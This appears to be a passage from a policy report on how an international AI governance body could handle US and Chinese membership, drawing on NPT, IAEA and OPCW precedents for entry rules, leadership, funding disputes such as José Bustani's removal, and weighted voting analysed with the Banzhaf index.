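Even if China helps draft an AI body's founding text, the founders still have to decide which states can join and how members will treat those that stay out. The two decisions are linked, because a state that loses nothing by staying out has little reason to accept inspections or limits to join.

### Entry rules

The simplest rule lets any state join by ratifying the treaty. The OPCW uses this rule and has 193 members. Under it, the United States could not keep China out. Other bodies admit only states that share their members' political values, a condition that China would either not meet or refuse to be judged on. A capability rule admits states that have the relevant technology, and China would meet it more easily than almost any US ally. Existing members can also choose whom to invite, which would give the United States a say over China's entry.

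Some bodies combine these rules. A state that wants to join the Wassenaar Arrangement must make or export the relevant goods, belong to other non-proliferation agreements and have effective export controls, and every existing member has to agree. But Wasil and colleagues note that the arrangement has no formal way to expel a member, so governments that regret Russia's presence can do little about it. The OPCW, by contrast, lets any state in but can suspend a member's rights, as it did with Syria in April 2021. That combination looks better for a rival power such as China, since nobody has to predict at the start how it will behave. However, China might respond to a suspension by leaving, and its departure would damage an AI body far more than Syria's could have damaged the OPCW.

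Guey and colleagues also compared the entry rules of the fifteen AI governance bodies and documents whose priorities they scored. From public founding texts, they recorded whether entry depended on shared values, capability or region, or was open to every state. They also rated breadth of membership from 0 (a narrow club) to 1 (a universal body). In the table, positive orientation scores again mean more stress on sovereignty, development and openness than on rights and safety.

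| Entry rule | Bodies and documents | Orientation scores |
|---|---|---|
| Open to every state | WAICO, China's 2023 initiative, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, the UN panel and dialogue | 0 to +2.0 |
| Shared values | Global Partnership on AI, network of AI safety institutes, G7 Hiroshima process, Council of Europe AI convention | −1.5 to −1.0 |
| Capability | OECD AI principles | −1.0 |
| Region | EU AI Act, ASEAN guide, African Union strategy | −2.0 to +1.5 |
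| "Club" | BRICS statement, Bletchley declaration, Seoul declaration | −1.0 to +2.0 |

Every body that screens members for values leans towards rights and safety, and none of the open ones does. Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO would be the first standing organisation to combine open membership with an agenda centred on sovereignty and development. They put only one other case in that category, China's 2023 declaration. The network of AI safety institutes, which overlaps with the group OpenAI wanted to build on in September, has the narrowest membership of the fifteen, at 0.25.

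The finding is less certain than it sounds. UNESCO's recommendation is just as open as WAICO and scores +1.0, only half a point below the Chinese declaration, and half a point is the smallest step the coders could give for a single principle. They had not tested whether other people would assign the same scores. They also labelled three cases "club", which is not one of the four entry rules in their method. Most importantly, they coded WAICO from China's proposal, a month before any government signed the agreement.

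The signed agreement mostly matches what Guey and colleagues predicted. Any state can join, according to SESEC's summary, and Xinhua reported that China's Foreign Ministry was still inviting more countries in November. Guey and colleagues also predicted little overlap between WAICO and the Global Partnership on AI, and only three of WAICO's first 37 members (Brazil, Senegal and Serbia) belong to both. The paper's low score for WAICO's organisation is out of date, though, because the agreement provides for a council and a secretariat.

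Britain avoided a values test in 2023 when it invited China to the AI summit at Bletchley Park. A permanent body could also avoid one by admitting states based on their AI capability, and American officials might find that rule easier to defend at home than one admitting everyone.

### Two classes of member

A treaty can give its members very unequal rights and still attract rival powers, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did. The United States and the Soviet Union worked out much of the text between themselves and presented identical drafts in August 1967. The nuclear-weapon states kept their arsenals but promised not to give nuclear weapons to anyone else and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline. All the other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards on their nuclear material. In return they got a right to civilian nuclear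 technology, a promise of help with it, and some assurance that their neighbours were not building a bomb. That assurance may have been worth more to them than the technology.

The inequality did not deter Washington or Moscow because both were in the privileged group, as was Beijing when it joined in 1992.

The states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty's lower class have resented their status ever since. India first tested a nuclear device in 1974, seven years after the cut-off date, so it could have joined only by giving up the option of a bomb. Indian officials called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid", and India never joined. In July 2017, 122 governments voted for a new treaty banning nuclear weapons, partly out of frustration at the slow pace of disarmament, but no nuclear-armed state supported it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived this resentment. Its members extended it indefinitely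 in 1995, and in its first fifty years only North Korea announced that it was leaving.

An AI treaty on this pattern might let the upper class of members train frontier models under supervision, while everyone else gave up such training in return for access to the results. China would certainly demand a place in the upper class. That would be awkward to do in public, because Beijing has told developing countries that every state has an equal right to AI. At WAICO's launch in Shanghai, Guterres said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", Xinhua reported, and some of the governments that attended would probably remember this if China made such a demand.

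Other governments would have a stronger complaint than the non-nuclear states had about the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Most countries had no serious plan to build a bomb, so they gave up little by signing. France, India, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates all have companies or institutes that train large AI models, and those models have ordinary commercial uses. Their governments would ask why they should close a promising industry while the United States and China kept theirs. They would probably want much more in return than the treaty offered.

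The drafters would also have to decide how a state gets into the upper class. The Non-Proliferation Treaty set a fixed date, so no country could get in by exploding a bomb after it. A fixed date for AI would permanently shut out later developers, who would resent it as India resented the Non-Proliferation Treaty's. A capability threshold would let them in, but it would reward states for building the large models the treaty was supposed to limit.

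The CWC suggests a way around this, since its rules for industry apply to chemical plants according to what they handle, whatever country they are in. An AI body could apply the same rules to every training run above a certain size. The United States and China would carry most of the burden because they have most of the large data centres, and neither would need a special status in the treaty. This would not settle who approves the training runs, but it would give Beijing formal equality without requiring other countries to accept a lower status.

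Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes more classes of state than the Non-Proliferation Treaty has. The project's nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other states and large companies could buy a share later, though the companies would not get votes. States outside the project would count as "in good standing" if they verifiably stayed below a limit on training and did not attack members. They would get a small part of the project's profits and access to some of its models. Members would cut off all AI-related trade with states that were not in good standing.

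Forethought would invite China to join, but not as a founder, because it presumes Washington would refuse that. China would therefore rank below New Zealand, and it is hard to imagine Beijing accepting this. The plan's best inducement for China is that every member could buy frontier chips. To offer that, Washington would have to lift its export controls on China, which may be harder for it than offering any of the plan's other inducements.

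### How the chemical convention made absence expensive

Forethought's trade cut-off has a precedent in the CWC, which restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that have not joined. OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals* explains that the convention lists these chemicals in three schedules, with stricter rules for the more dangerous ones.

| Schedule | Example | Exports to non-members |
|---|---|---|
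| 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | Banned |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | Allowed with a certificate for three years, then banned |
| 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics and once as a poison gas | Allowed with a certificate |

The importing government had to issue the certificate. The convention's text, which the OPCW publishes, required that government to name the final users and promise that nobody would pass the chemicals on or use them for weapons.

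Schedule 2 probably mattered most to companies, because Schedule 1 chemicals have hardly any commercial market and trade in Schedule 3 chemicals could continue with some paperwork. The ban on trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members covered both imports and exports. It applied after 28 April 2000, according to vLex's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*, which reproduces American rules. A country that stayed out would lose its suppliers and customers for these chemicals in every member state, even if its industry was peaceful.

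This helped persuade the American chemical industry to lobby for joining. Companies had also been closely involved in the negotiations to protect their interests. Their trade association supported ratification unconditionally, according to *Ratify the Chemical Weapons Treaty as a Force Against Terrorism*, a Los Angeles Times opinion article by supporters of the convention. *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a paper opposing the convention from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, also accepted that American exporters would face stricter limits if the United States stayed out. It suggested that the industry hoped to sell more chemicals to countries like Iran.

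The date the convention took effect also put pressure on the Senate, which voted five days earlier, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention*. The three-year delay before the Schedule 2 ban gave slower legislatures time to ratify before the ban hurt their companies.

In the Senate debate on the Chemical Weapons Convention, Jon Kyl of Arizona objected that the rewards for joining undermined existing controls. The members of the Australia Group, then 29 countries, refused to sell weapons-related chemicals to buyers they distrusted. Kyl argued that the convention would require its members to drop such restrictions on one another, so Iran could join and then demand to trade (Congressional Record, 1997). The Senate responded with a condition protecting the Australia Group, which still exists. An AI body that offered chips to its members would face the same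 objection about China.

Kyl also pointed out that most of the countries suspected of having chemical weapons had not signed, including Libya, Iraq and Syria. All three eventually joined, but trade restrictions seem to have had little influence on their decisions. Libya joined in 2004 as part of a settlement with Washington and London over its weapons programmes, Iraq in 2009 under a new government, and Syria in 2013 when the United States was threatening air strikes. The restrictions seem to have worked best on countries with large export industries and little desire to keep the weapons. China has large export industries, but it also wants to keep its frontier AI.

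### What could play that role in AI

Advanced chips seem comparable to the listed chemicals because only a few companies make them and training a frontier model takes large numbers of them. But the United States already refuses to sell China its best chips, so it has little left to withhold. It could promise to sell more if China joined, though that promise would probably matter less to China each year as Chinese chips improved.

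Members could also withhold their models from non-members. This would hurt a country with no AI developers of its own, though perhaps not much. In CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), the economist Alicia García Herrero observes that recent Chinese models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 approach frontier quality at a fraction of Western prices. Anyone can download and run the leading Chinese models. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, adds that American rules on access change so quickly that China may look like the more predictable supplier. Losing American models would therefore inconvenience many countries but hardly matter to China.

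Closing markets would come nearest to what the CWC did. If members allowed only companies from member countries to sell AI services in their markets, Chinese companies that wanted customers in Europe or Japan would have a reason to lobby Beijing. But García Herrero says that fierce competition and free models leave Chinese developers with very little profit, which suggests they would lose little if those markets closed. Customs checks also cannot stop people from downloading models. And China could retaliate, for example by restricting exports of the rare-earth metals that chipmakers use, whereas no country outside the CWC could put much pressure on its members.

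The threat of exclusion therefore seems useful mainly for recruiting countries that import their AI. To recruit China, Washington would probably do better to offer something China lacks. The most likely candidates are fewer restrictions on chips and some influence over American laboratories.

### When China applied to supplier clubs

Exporters of sensitive technology have sometimes formed clubs to coordinate what they sell and to whom. China applied to two of them in 2004, and only one admitted it.

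The Nuclear Suppliers Group began after India's 1974 nuclear test. By 2004 China was exporting reactors, so the members had good reason to want it bound by their rules. The United States supported its application. China agreed to sell nuclear equipment only to countries that accepted IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear activities, but it kept an exception for work it had already promised in Pakistan. It later agreed to build two more Pakistani reactors and claimed the exception covered them. The United States disagreed but could not stop the sale.

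Membership also gave China influence over who could join next. The group decides by consensus, and in 2016 China led the opposition to India's application, arguing that India had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Any AI body that admits new members by consensus should expect Beijing to oppose some applicants too, perhaps including a close American partner.

The Missile Technology Control Regime, which the G7 countries set up in 1987, covers missiles and their parts. China promised during the 1990s to follow the regime's main guidelines, and in 2002 it published its own list of controlled missile items. However, the United States was still imposing sanctions on Chinese companies for missile-related sales, and China's application to join failed. Since then, China has had no part in revising the regime's lists and no chance to block changes to them.

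Neither club clearly made the better choice. Admission did not end China's reactor sales to Pakistan, and the prospect of membership may have encouraged China to write its missile controls. In both cases, the members judged China as a seller. A club that restricted advanced chips would judge it as a buyer and would exist largely to keep the chips away from it, so the 2004 precedent gives little reason to expect that such a club would admit China. A club that set rules for publishing powerful models would be a closer match, because China is the leading supplier of free ones and the club would achieve very little without it.

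Forethought's plan would reverse the usual rule in these clubs by admitting any applicant willing to invest and follow the rules, unless members with two-thirds of the votes decided to exclude it. The United States would have 52 per cent of the equity on which votes depend, so it would normally need allies to keep China out. This limit on US control would reassure the Chinese government, though it might alarm the US Senate.

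### Who represents China

Even an open entry rule has to define what counts as a state, and China and Taiwan disagree about whether Taiwan is one. The government in Taipei represented China at the IAEA from 1957. In October 1971 the UN General Assembly gave China's seat to the People's Republic, and about six weeks later the IAEA's board also recognised Beijing as China's only representative. Taiwan lost its membership immediately, but Beijing did not take up the seat until 1984, leaving China unrepresented at the agency for twelve years.

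Inspectors kept visiting Taiwan's nuclear facilities throughout, under the arrangement with the United States. Beijing tolerated this, perhaps because it had more to fear from a Taiwanese bomb than anyone else. Taiwan did have a secret weapons programme, which it finally shut down in 1988 under American pressure.

Taiwan is still outside the UN. *A table, not a seat* (Huljak, 2026) reports that Taiwan launched its own disaster-management alliance in September 2026, and that President Lai Ching-te called it the first intergovernmental organisation Taiwan had founded and led in 55 years. Taiwan does not appear able to join WAICO, even as an observer. SESEC reports that WAICO's council can give observer status to non-member states and intergovernmental organisations, but Beijing considers Taiwan to be neither.

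An AI body could not easily leave Taiwan out, because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) restricts trade with non-members, and under its wording Taiwan's chemical companies are treated like those of a country that refused to join, even though Taiwan cannot join. If an AI body copied that rule and let its members trade advanced chips only with one another, they would be cut off from their main supplier.

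Other organisations have avoided the problem by using a word other than "state" for their members. Taiwan joined the World Trade Organization in January 2002 as a "separate customs territory", three weeks after China. Forethought borrows this approach by opening membership to "economic areas", and it calls Taiwan "Chinese Taipei", its name at the Olympics. It also leaves Taiwan off the list of founders to make Chinese membership more likely, although it chose several founders for their role in the chip industry, in which Taiwan also has a part. Observer status would be less secure than membership. Taiwan attended the World Health Organization's annual assembly as an observer from 2009 to 2016, then lost its invitation after electing a president whom Beijing distrusted.

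Taiwan may also object. To count chips, the body would need to know how many Taiwan's factories make and who buys them, and China could learn a lot from those figures. Taiwan would be giving them to an organisation in which China had a vote and Taiwan might not. The secretariat could keep the factory data confidential and publish only totals, but Taiwan would still have to trust a staff that included Chinese officials. American officials would probably share these doubts, because the United States depends on the same factories.

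## What leading the body would consist of

The parts of leadership differ in how much control they give the United States and in how much Beijing would notice them. The table gives a rough judgement of both for each part.

| Part of leadership | Control it gives | Visibility to a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the first draft | Large at first, less once others amend the text | Fairly high, but soon in the past |
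| Hosting the headquarters | Small, mainly over who can attend | Very high |
| Naming the director | Large, within limits set by the board | Very high |
| Supplying staff and technical knowledge | Large | Low |
| Paying the budget | Large if members fear losing the money | Low until payments stop |
| Running operations | Very large | High for anyone who deals with the body |

The headquarters and the director's nationality attract the most attention, but a country can have a great deal of influence without either. Hosting a body also gives a country only limited control over it. When the United States, which hosts the UN, refused a visa to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat in 1988, the General Assembly moved its debate to Geneva to hear him. Training inspectors is a less visible source of influence, and Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, has trained IAEA inspectors for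 decades. Running operations can matter most, as it did in Intelsat's early years, when an American company managed the satellites.

### Vienna and the IAEA's directors

The IAEA's founders chose Vienna as its seat. Austria had declared itself neutral in 1955, after Soviet and Western occupation troops left, so neither side would host the other.

They were less careful about the director. The United States pressed for Sterling Cole, a Republican congressman who had chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy. The Soviet Union had expected a director from a neutral country and accepted Cole reluctantly. He served one four-year term.

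His successor in 1961 was Sigvard Eklund, a physicist from neutral Sweden. The Soviet Union opposed him too, because it wanted a director from a developing country. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, doubted that any international official could be neutral. He had recently proposed replacing the UN Secretary-General with a committee of three, one each from the West, the Soviet bloc and the neutral countries. But the Soviet Union learned to work with Eklund, who stayed for twenty years. The directors since then have come from Sweden, Egypt, Japan and Argentina, none of which has nuclear weapons.

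Washington gave up some control of the agency but kept a say in who leads it and how it is run. Wasil and colleagues explain that the board picks the director by a two-thirds majority and the General Conference approves the choice. The United States has always had a seat on the board. The director appoints many of the senior staff, and an American has usually run the department that handles money and personnel.

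### Who pays, and who pays late

China now pays almost as much as the United States in both agencies. The OPCW's *Scale of Assessments for 2026* (2025) sets the American share of members' dues at 22 per cent, or €17.6 million, and the Chinese share at 20.2 per cent, or €16.2 million. China's share was 12.1 per cent in one earlier scale (OPCW, 2021) and 15.4 per cent in another (OPCW, 2024). These shares follow the UN's scale, which depends mostly on national income but caps every country at 22 per cent, so China could soon pay as much as the United States.

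As the country with the highest UN rate, the United States pays a basic rate of 25 per cent at the IAEA, according to the agency's *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025). The same formula gives China about 19 per cent.

Both countries have increasingly paid the IAEA late, according to *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, a September 2026 column in The Korea Times co-written by a former chief of staff to IAEA directors. The column calls the delays "bullying behaviour". Rafael Grossi, the current director, had warned in June that the agency might soon be unable to meet its legal obligations. It had enough money to operate only until mid-August, according to *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency*, an EU statement to the board. Nearly a third of the dues for 2025, €124.2 million, was still unpaid,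 according to a separate EU statement.

Grossi had faced a similar shortage in 2023. World Nuclear News' *IAEA to run out of money within weeks, Grossi warns* reports that he thanked the American ambassador for letting the agency use some money "in a creative way" to get through the month. An agency in that position will probably be reluctant to antagonize the ambassador.

The OPCW is in worse trouble. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the organisation was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because of unpaid American dues. The new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that operations would pause in December. The OPCW may have to suspend its work on destroying banned munitions in Syria just when the new government there has been helping to clear up what remains of the old regime's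 chemical weapons. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) adds that Washington has halted its funding for finding and destroying such weapons.

Late payment sometimes results from budget timing rather than an attempt to apply pressure. The American fiscal year starts in October and the OPCW's in January, and the Congressional Research Service's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)* attributes some past delays to this mismatch. The current shortage looks more deliberate. Stricker (2026), in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*, describes reported limits on funding for two agencies that the State Department had credited with directly advancing American security.

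Losing its vote, the usual penalty for not paying, does little to restrain a large contributor. An IAEA member loses its vote only when it is more than two years behind, but the agency can run short of cash within months if the United States or China withholds its dues. Large contributors can also gain influence by giving extra money to programmes they favour. The United States has long done this at the IAEA, and China now does too, according to the Korea Times column.

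### The removal of José Bustani

The dismissal of the OPCW's first director-general, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, is probably the clearest case of a large contributor using its money to control an agency. He took office in May 1997. Three years later the members renewed his appointment by acclamation, a year early, for a second term due to end in May 2005.

Britain and other large contributors complained to Bustani in February 2001 about deep cuts to inspections, and in April about weak financial controls, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (2002), the record of the British Parliament. Early in 2002 the United States asked Brazil to arrange his departure, then asked him to resign.

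The American charges against Bustani were mainly about management. *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (Brugger, 2002) reports that the United States blamed his handling of money for a financial crisis in which the OPCW could carry out only 55 per cent of that year's planned inspections. The United States also accused him of threatening punitive inspections in five countries that had complained to him, and objected to his offering OPCW inspectors for the UN's work in Iraq. An American official said the last straw was his attempt to remove his Australian deputy, John Gee.

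Bustani answered in the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General at the Special Session* (2002). He blamed three years of inadequate budgets for the cuts and said the external auditor had just given his accounts a clean report. He believed his real offence was treating all members equally, by insisting that inspectors get the same access in every country and refusing to give a member he did not name a copy of every inspection report.

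He had also been trying to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have opened the country to OPCW inspectors. He recalled in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *To ousted boss, arms watchdog was seen as an obstacle in Iraq* that these plans "caused an uproar in Washington". The United States invaded Iraq the following year, partly on the grounds that it was hiding chemical weapons. The timing makes his explanation plausible, but the earlier British complaints suggest that the criticism of his management was not just a pretext.

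On 21 March 2002 the United States asked the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council to call for his resignation. Seventeen members voted in favour, five voted against and 18 abstained, so the motion fell short of the required two-thirds of all council members. The United States then called a special session of the full membership, where it needed only two-thirds of those voting for or against. On 22 April the motion passed by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. China and Russia were among the seven, according to the OPCW's *Report of the First Special Session* (2002). About a third of the OPCW's 145 members had voted in favour.

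Money probably affected the result. An OPCW official told Brugger that the United States had implicitly threatened to withhold the rest of its dues if Bustani stayed. Bustani told the delegates that this came to six million euros and asked them, "Is the OPCW's independence this cheap?" The Sun Journal reported that 15 of the 113 countries represented had no vote because they were too far behind on their dues.

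Bustani took his case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. The OPCW argued that his dismissal was a political decision that no court could review. The tribunal rejected that argument in *Judgment No. 2232*, delivered in July 2003. It held that ending an official's appointment was an administrative act even if the reasons were political, and that allowing members to dismiss a director at will would leave officials vulnerable to political pressure. It set the decision aside and awarded him the salary for the rest of his term, less what he had already received on leaving, plus €50,000 in damages and €5,000 in costs.

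Bustani had not asked for his job back, and the members had chosen an Argentine, Rogelio Pfirter, to replace him a year earlier (Gordon, 2002, *New OPCW Head Appointed*). The OPCW had to pay the compensation, so China in effect helped pay it, although it had voted to keep Bustani.

The affair showed other members that Washington could remove a director without a veto or extra votes, provided enough allies went along. In 2005, however, the United States tried to deny the IAEA's Mohamed ElBaradei a third term, after he had contradicted its claims about Iraq's nuclear programme. It found almost no support, and he was reappointed.

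China would not be so helpless today. It paid less than 2 per cent of the OPCW's dues in 2002, and at ten times that share it could make a similar threat itself. The founders of an AI body should therefore expect both countries to press its director. A fixed term would help, as would a rule that members can dismiss a director only for serious misconduct and after an independent hearing.

### A network run from CAISI

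OpenAI's plan for a network of national institutes, with CAISI as the American one, would give the United States more direct control. US Commerce Department staff would design and run the American tests and store the results. If CAISI also coordinated the network, the department would have a large say in the agenda and in whose evidence counted.

The Chemical Weapons Convention protects the independence of the OPCW's secretariat by forbidding its staff to seek or receive instructions from any government. The Administrative Tribunal relied on this provision in Bustani's case. CAISI's staff, by contrast, have to follow the commerce secretary's instructions. Washington needed two attempts and 48 votes to remove Bustani. The commerce secretary could replace the head of CAISI quickly, and partner governments would have no say.

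China has more specific reasons to distrust the office. The Commerce Department also runs the export controls on AI chips, so a Chinese company that gave CAISI an unreleased model would be showing it to the department that restricts its hardware. When the department gave CAISI its present name in June 2025, it listed American dominance of international AI standards among the aims. That September, CAISI published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek weaker and less secure than American ones, and the commerce secretary used the occasion to warn against relying on foreign AI. The findings may well have been right, but Beijing would be unlikely to accept the office as a neutral judge.

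These objections matter much less for a network of American partners. CAISI already exists, it can draw on classified information, and American developers already work with it. OpenAI says that testing by CAISI and its British counterpart led to concrete improvements in OpenAI's systems. A new secretariat might need years to hire staff as good as CAISI's.

Some of the work could also move out of government. OpenAI helped found the Appia Foundation, which is hosted by the Linux Foundation and will write open specifications for assessing AI systems. Chinese developers could adopt such specifications without dealing with the Commerce Department. But companies such as OpenAI would help write the criteria for judging their own products.

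### Whether to lead openly

Supporters of strong leadership point out that somebody has to do the work of setting up an organisation before anyone benefits from it. The economic historian Charles Kindleberger blamed the depth of the Great Depression partly on the lack of a country both able and willing to stabilise the world economy. The IAEA might not exist if the United States had not pressed ahead with it. Congress would also be more willing to pay for an AI body that it thought the United States controlled.

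The opposing argument is that the more openly the United States leads, the harder it is for China to join. Chinese leaders would have to explain to their own public, and to the developing countries they claim to speak for, why they had accepted a body with an American director and a headquarters in an American city. They could instead stay out and point to WAICO as an alternative.

The World Bank seems to contradict this. Its headquarters are in Washington, every president has been American, and the United States has the most votes, yet the People's Republic took up China's seat in 1980 because it wanted the bank's loans and advice. The Soviet Union attended the 1944 conference that designed the bank but never became a member, and a Soviet delegate later dismissed the bank and the International Monetary Fund as branches of Wall Street. Visible leadership therefore seems to put off mainly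 those rivals that need little from the body. China needs much less from an American AI organisation than it needed from the World Bank in 1980, so the argument for leading discreetly is fairly strong.

The two arguments partly apply to different stages. Washington could lead openly while recruiting partners and writing a draft, then give up its most visible privileges when China joined, provided the founding text set an expiry date for them.

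### Keeping most of the influence

Putting the headquarters in a neutral city, such as Geneva or Vienna, would be the smallest concession for the United States. The director could come from a country without frontier AI developers. The secretariat would have to borrow people and methods, and many would probably come from the United States, which would still have the leading laboratories and many of the best testers.

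Paired deputies would give each power a senior official in the secretariat. The IAEA has done something similar by custom. A Russian has usually run its nuclear energy department, and from 2015 Chinese officials ran the department that helps developing countries. In an AI body, an American deputy might run testing while a Chinese deputy ran training and access, though Beijing would probably recognize that testing was the more important job. Neither deputy should have a veto over the director, because vetoes were the main flaw in Khrushchev's committee of three. The quarrel over John Gee also suggests that the founding text should specify who can dismiss a deputy.

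For limits on frontier development, the two governments might do without a director. According to Wasil and colleagues, the commissions that oversaw the START treaties consisted of American and Russian diplomats, military officers and technical experts, and each government trained its own inspectors. Neither side led, which made the arrangement acceptable to both but left nobody to keep the work going when one side stopped attending.

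Rotating the chair is easier to agree on than sharing the staff, and the leading country gives up less by doing it. A chair mostly controls the agenda and the order of speakers, and a country that dislikes the current chair can wait a year for the next. A hostile chair could waste that year, so rotation suits a body whose secretariat can work without much direction.

The closest precedent for shared American and Chinese leadership is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. Each of its working groups has two co-chairs, generally one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Susan Solomon of the United States and Qin Dahe of China co-chaired the group that reported on the physical science in 2007. The US government paid for the group's support staff, who worked in Boulder, Colorado, so the United States kept much of the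 daily work even though it shared the chair.

An AI assessment panel could copy this almost exactly, but it should pay its support staff from a common budget. In 2025 the Trump administration ended the contract for another working group's support staff and kept that group's American co-chair from attending a meeting in China.

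## Counting votes when two members are far stronger than the rest

The United States and China would each want to know which decisions they could block under a voting rule. That depends on both how many votes they have and how many a decision needs. A country with 35 votes out of 100 could block any decision that needs a two-thirds majority, but could not by itself block one that needs a simple majority.

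Suppose an AI body has five members: the United States with 35 votes, China with 25, the European Union (voting as one) with 20, and India and Japan with 10 each.

### Four rules and who can block

Under the consensus rule, any of the five members can block a decision by objecting, Japan as easily as the United States, so vote counts don't matter. This completely protects China from being outvoted by American allies, but it gives every other member the same power to block. At the Conference on Disarmament, the rule has let single members hold up negotiations for years.

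If each state has one vote, three of the five can pass an ordinary decision and four can pass one that needs a two-thirds majority. The United States has the same vote as Japan, and in a body of nearly 200 states it would have about half a per cent of the votes. The United States has avoided this rule when it could. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) reports that within a month of passing its 1962 satellite law, the United States decided to keep the Intelsat negotiations away from the UN. It expected developing countries to insist on equal votes, and it feared that the Soviet Union would use the UN to cause delay.

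Reserved seats guarantee certain states a place on the board. Each seat usually carries one vote, like any other, so a state that holds one can still be outvoted. The UN Security Council is unusual in also giving its permanent members a veto.

Weighted voting gives members different numbers of votes, as in the example. Opponents can block a decision if they hold enough votes to leave its supporters short, so the threshold matters a great deal:

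- With 51 votes needed, nobody can block alone. The United States and the EU can outvote China, and China, the EU and India can outvote the United States.
- With 67 needed, the United States can block alone. China can block with any one partner.
- With 76 needed, the United States and China can each block alone.

In the last case, China has just enough votes to block a decision. If the threshold were 75, the other four members could pass one without it.

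### Measuring power instead of votes

The Banzhaf index measures how often a member's vote turns a losing group into a winning one. It is named after John Banzhaf, an American lawyer who showed in 1965 that the votes of some members of a county board in New York could never change a result.

The index looks at every group of members with enough votes to win and counts how many times each member is essential. A member is essential if the group would lose without it. With 51 votes needed, for example, the United States and the EU win together with 55, and each is essential. If India joins them, the group has 65 votes and India is not essential, because the other two would win anyway.

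| Votes needed | US | China | EU | India | Japan | Winning groups, out of 32 possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| 67 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 76 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

At a threshold of 51, China's five extra votes give it no more power than the EU. At 67, the EU has only as much power as Japan, which has half as many votes, while China's share of the total count rises from 23 to 30 per cent. At 76, China has as much power as the United States, with the same number of votes as before. Chinese negotiators should therefore care at least as much about the threshold as about how many votes they get.

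The drawback of a high threshold is that fewer decisions pass. At 76, every winning group has to include the United States, China, and either the EU or both India and Japan. This still improves on the two-power council in the MIRI draft, because the other members have some influence.

The index treats every possible group as equally likely, which is unrealistic when some members are allies. Suppose the EU and Japan always vote with the United States, giving the three of them 65 votes. If a decision needs 51 votes, they always win, and China's votes can't change the result. If it needs 67, they must find two more votes, which India could supply, so India would often decide whether China was outvoted. If it needs 76, they would be one vote short even with India's support, and they would need China.

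If allies vote together, only the highest of the three thresholds protects China, which already has a veto that works this way in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. The United States would be fairly safe at 67, but at 51 it would depend on its allies' loyalty.

### The IAEA's seats for the most capable

The IAEA's Statute gives each of the 35 states on the Board of Governors one vote. Each year the outgoing board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". If any of eight world regions has no member among the ten, the board also designates the most advanced member from that region. In practice, the board designates 13 members. The General Conference elects the other 22 for two-year terms, nearly all of them by regional quota.

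Most decisions need a simple majority of those voting, and the budget needs two-thirds. Neither the United States nor China can block anything alone. If all 35 members vote, the 13 designated states need five others to win an ordinary vote. They can block a budget if they vote together, since that takes only 12 votes.

States with advanced nuclear industries have valued that power. When Spain proposed a larger board in 1985, Belgium said no reform had a chance unless it kept the "blocking third", according to *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history of the board based on the agency's archives.

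The designated states held a majority on the first board in 1957, with 13 of the 23 seats, but their share has shrunk because nearly all the seats added since have been filled by election. India had warned during the drafting that a board dominated by a few industrial countries would create a "colonial situation".

The Soviet Union had a designated seat on the board from the start, but in 1961 its delegate still objected to the "automatic voting majority" of the Western powers and their allies. Moscow wanted to divide the board equally among socialist, capitalist and neutral countries, but never formally proposed this. It lost the argument and stayed in the agency. It could probably accept being outvoted because the board had no power over its weapons.

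China's arrival in 1984 caused much less trouble. The board agreed "unanimously and even without any discussion" to recommend another designated seat for China. The amendment took effect only in 1990, but Mayhew notes that China has sat on the board since 1984. It presumably helped that no existing member had to give up a seat.

By then, developing countries had spent seven years asking for more elected seats. In 1999 they won an amendment that would enlarge the board to 43, but it still has not taken effect. By 2025 it had 68 of the 120 acceptances it needed, and that threshold rises as more states join the agency.

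This history is fairly encouraging for an AI body that reserves seats for the most capable states. Such a rule let a rival join at the top rank without anyone voting on whether they liked its government. In an AI treaty, the rule would also avoid naming the United States or China, which should make equal treatment easier for both governments to defend.

Measuring capability is a harder problem. In 1982 Spain suggested using nuclear generating capacity. Six years later a working group tried six ways of dividing the seats, using factors such as population, research capability and financial contributions, and reported "the futility of adopting any single factor". Governments would have the same argument about AI. Counting advanced chips would favour the United States, while counting downloads of free models would favour China. But both countries would qualify on any sensible measure, so the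 serious disputes would be over the last few seats.

### The OPCW's council

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article VIII* divides the 41 seats on the OPCW's Executive Council among regions and gives no state a permanent seat. Under the article, some of each region's seats should normally go to the countries with the largest chemical industries.

| Region | Seats | Seats normally for the largest chemical industries |
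|---|---|---|
| Africa | 9 | 3 |
| Asia | 9 | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 5 | 1 |
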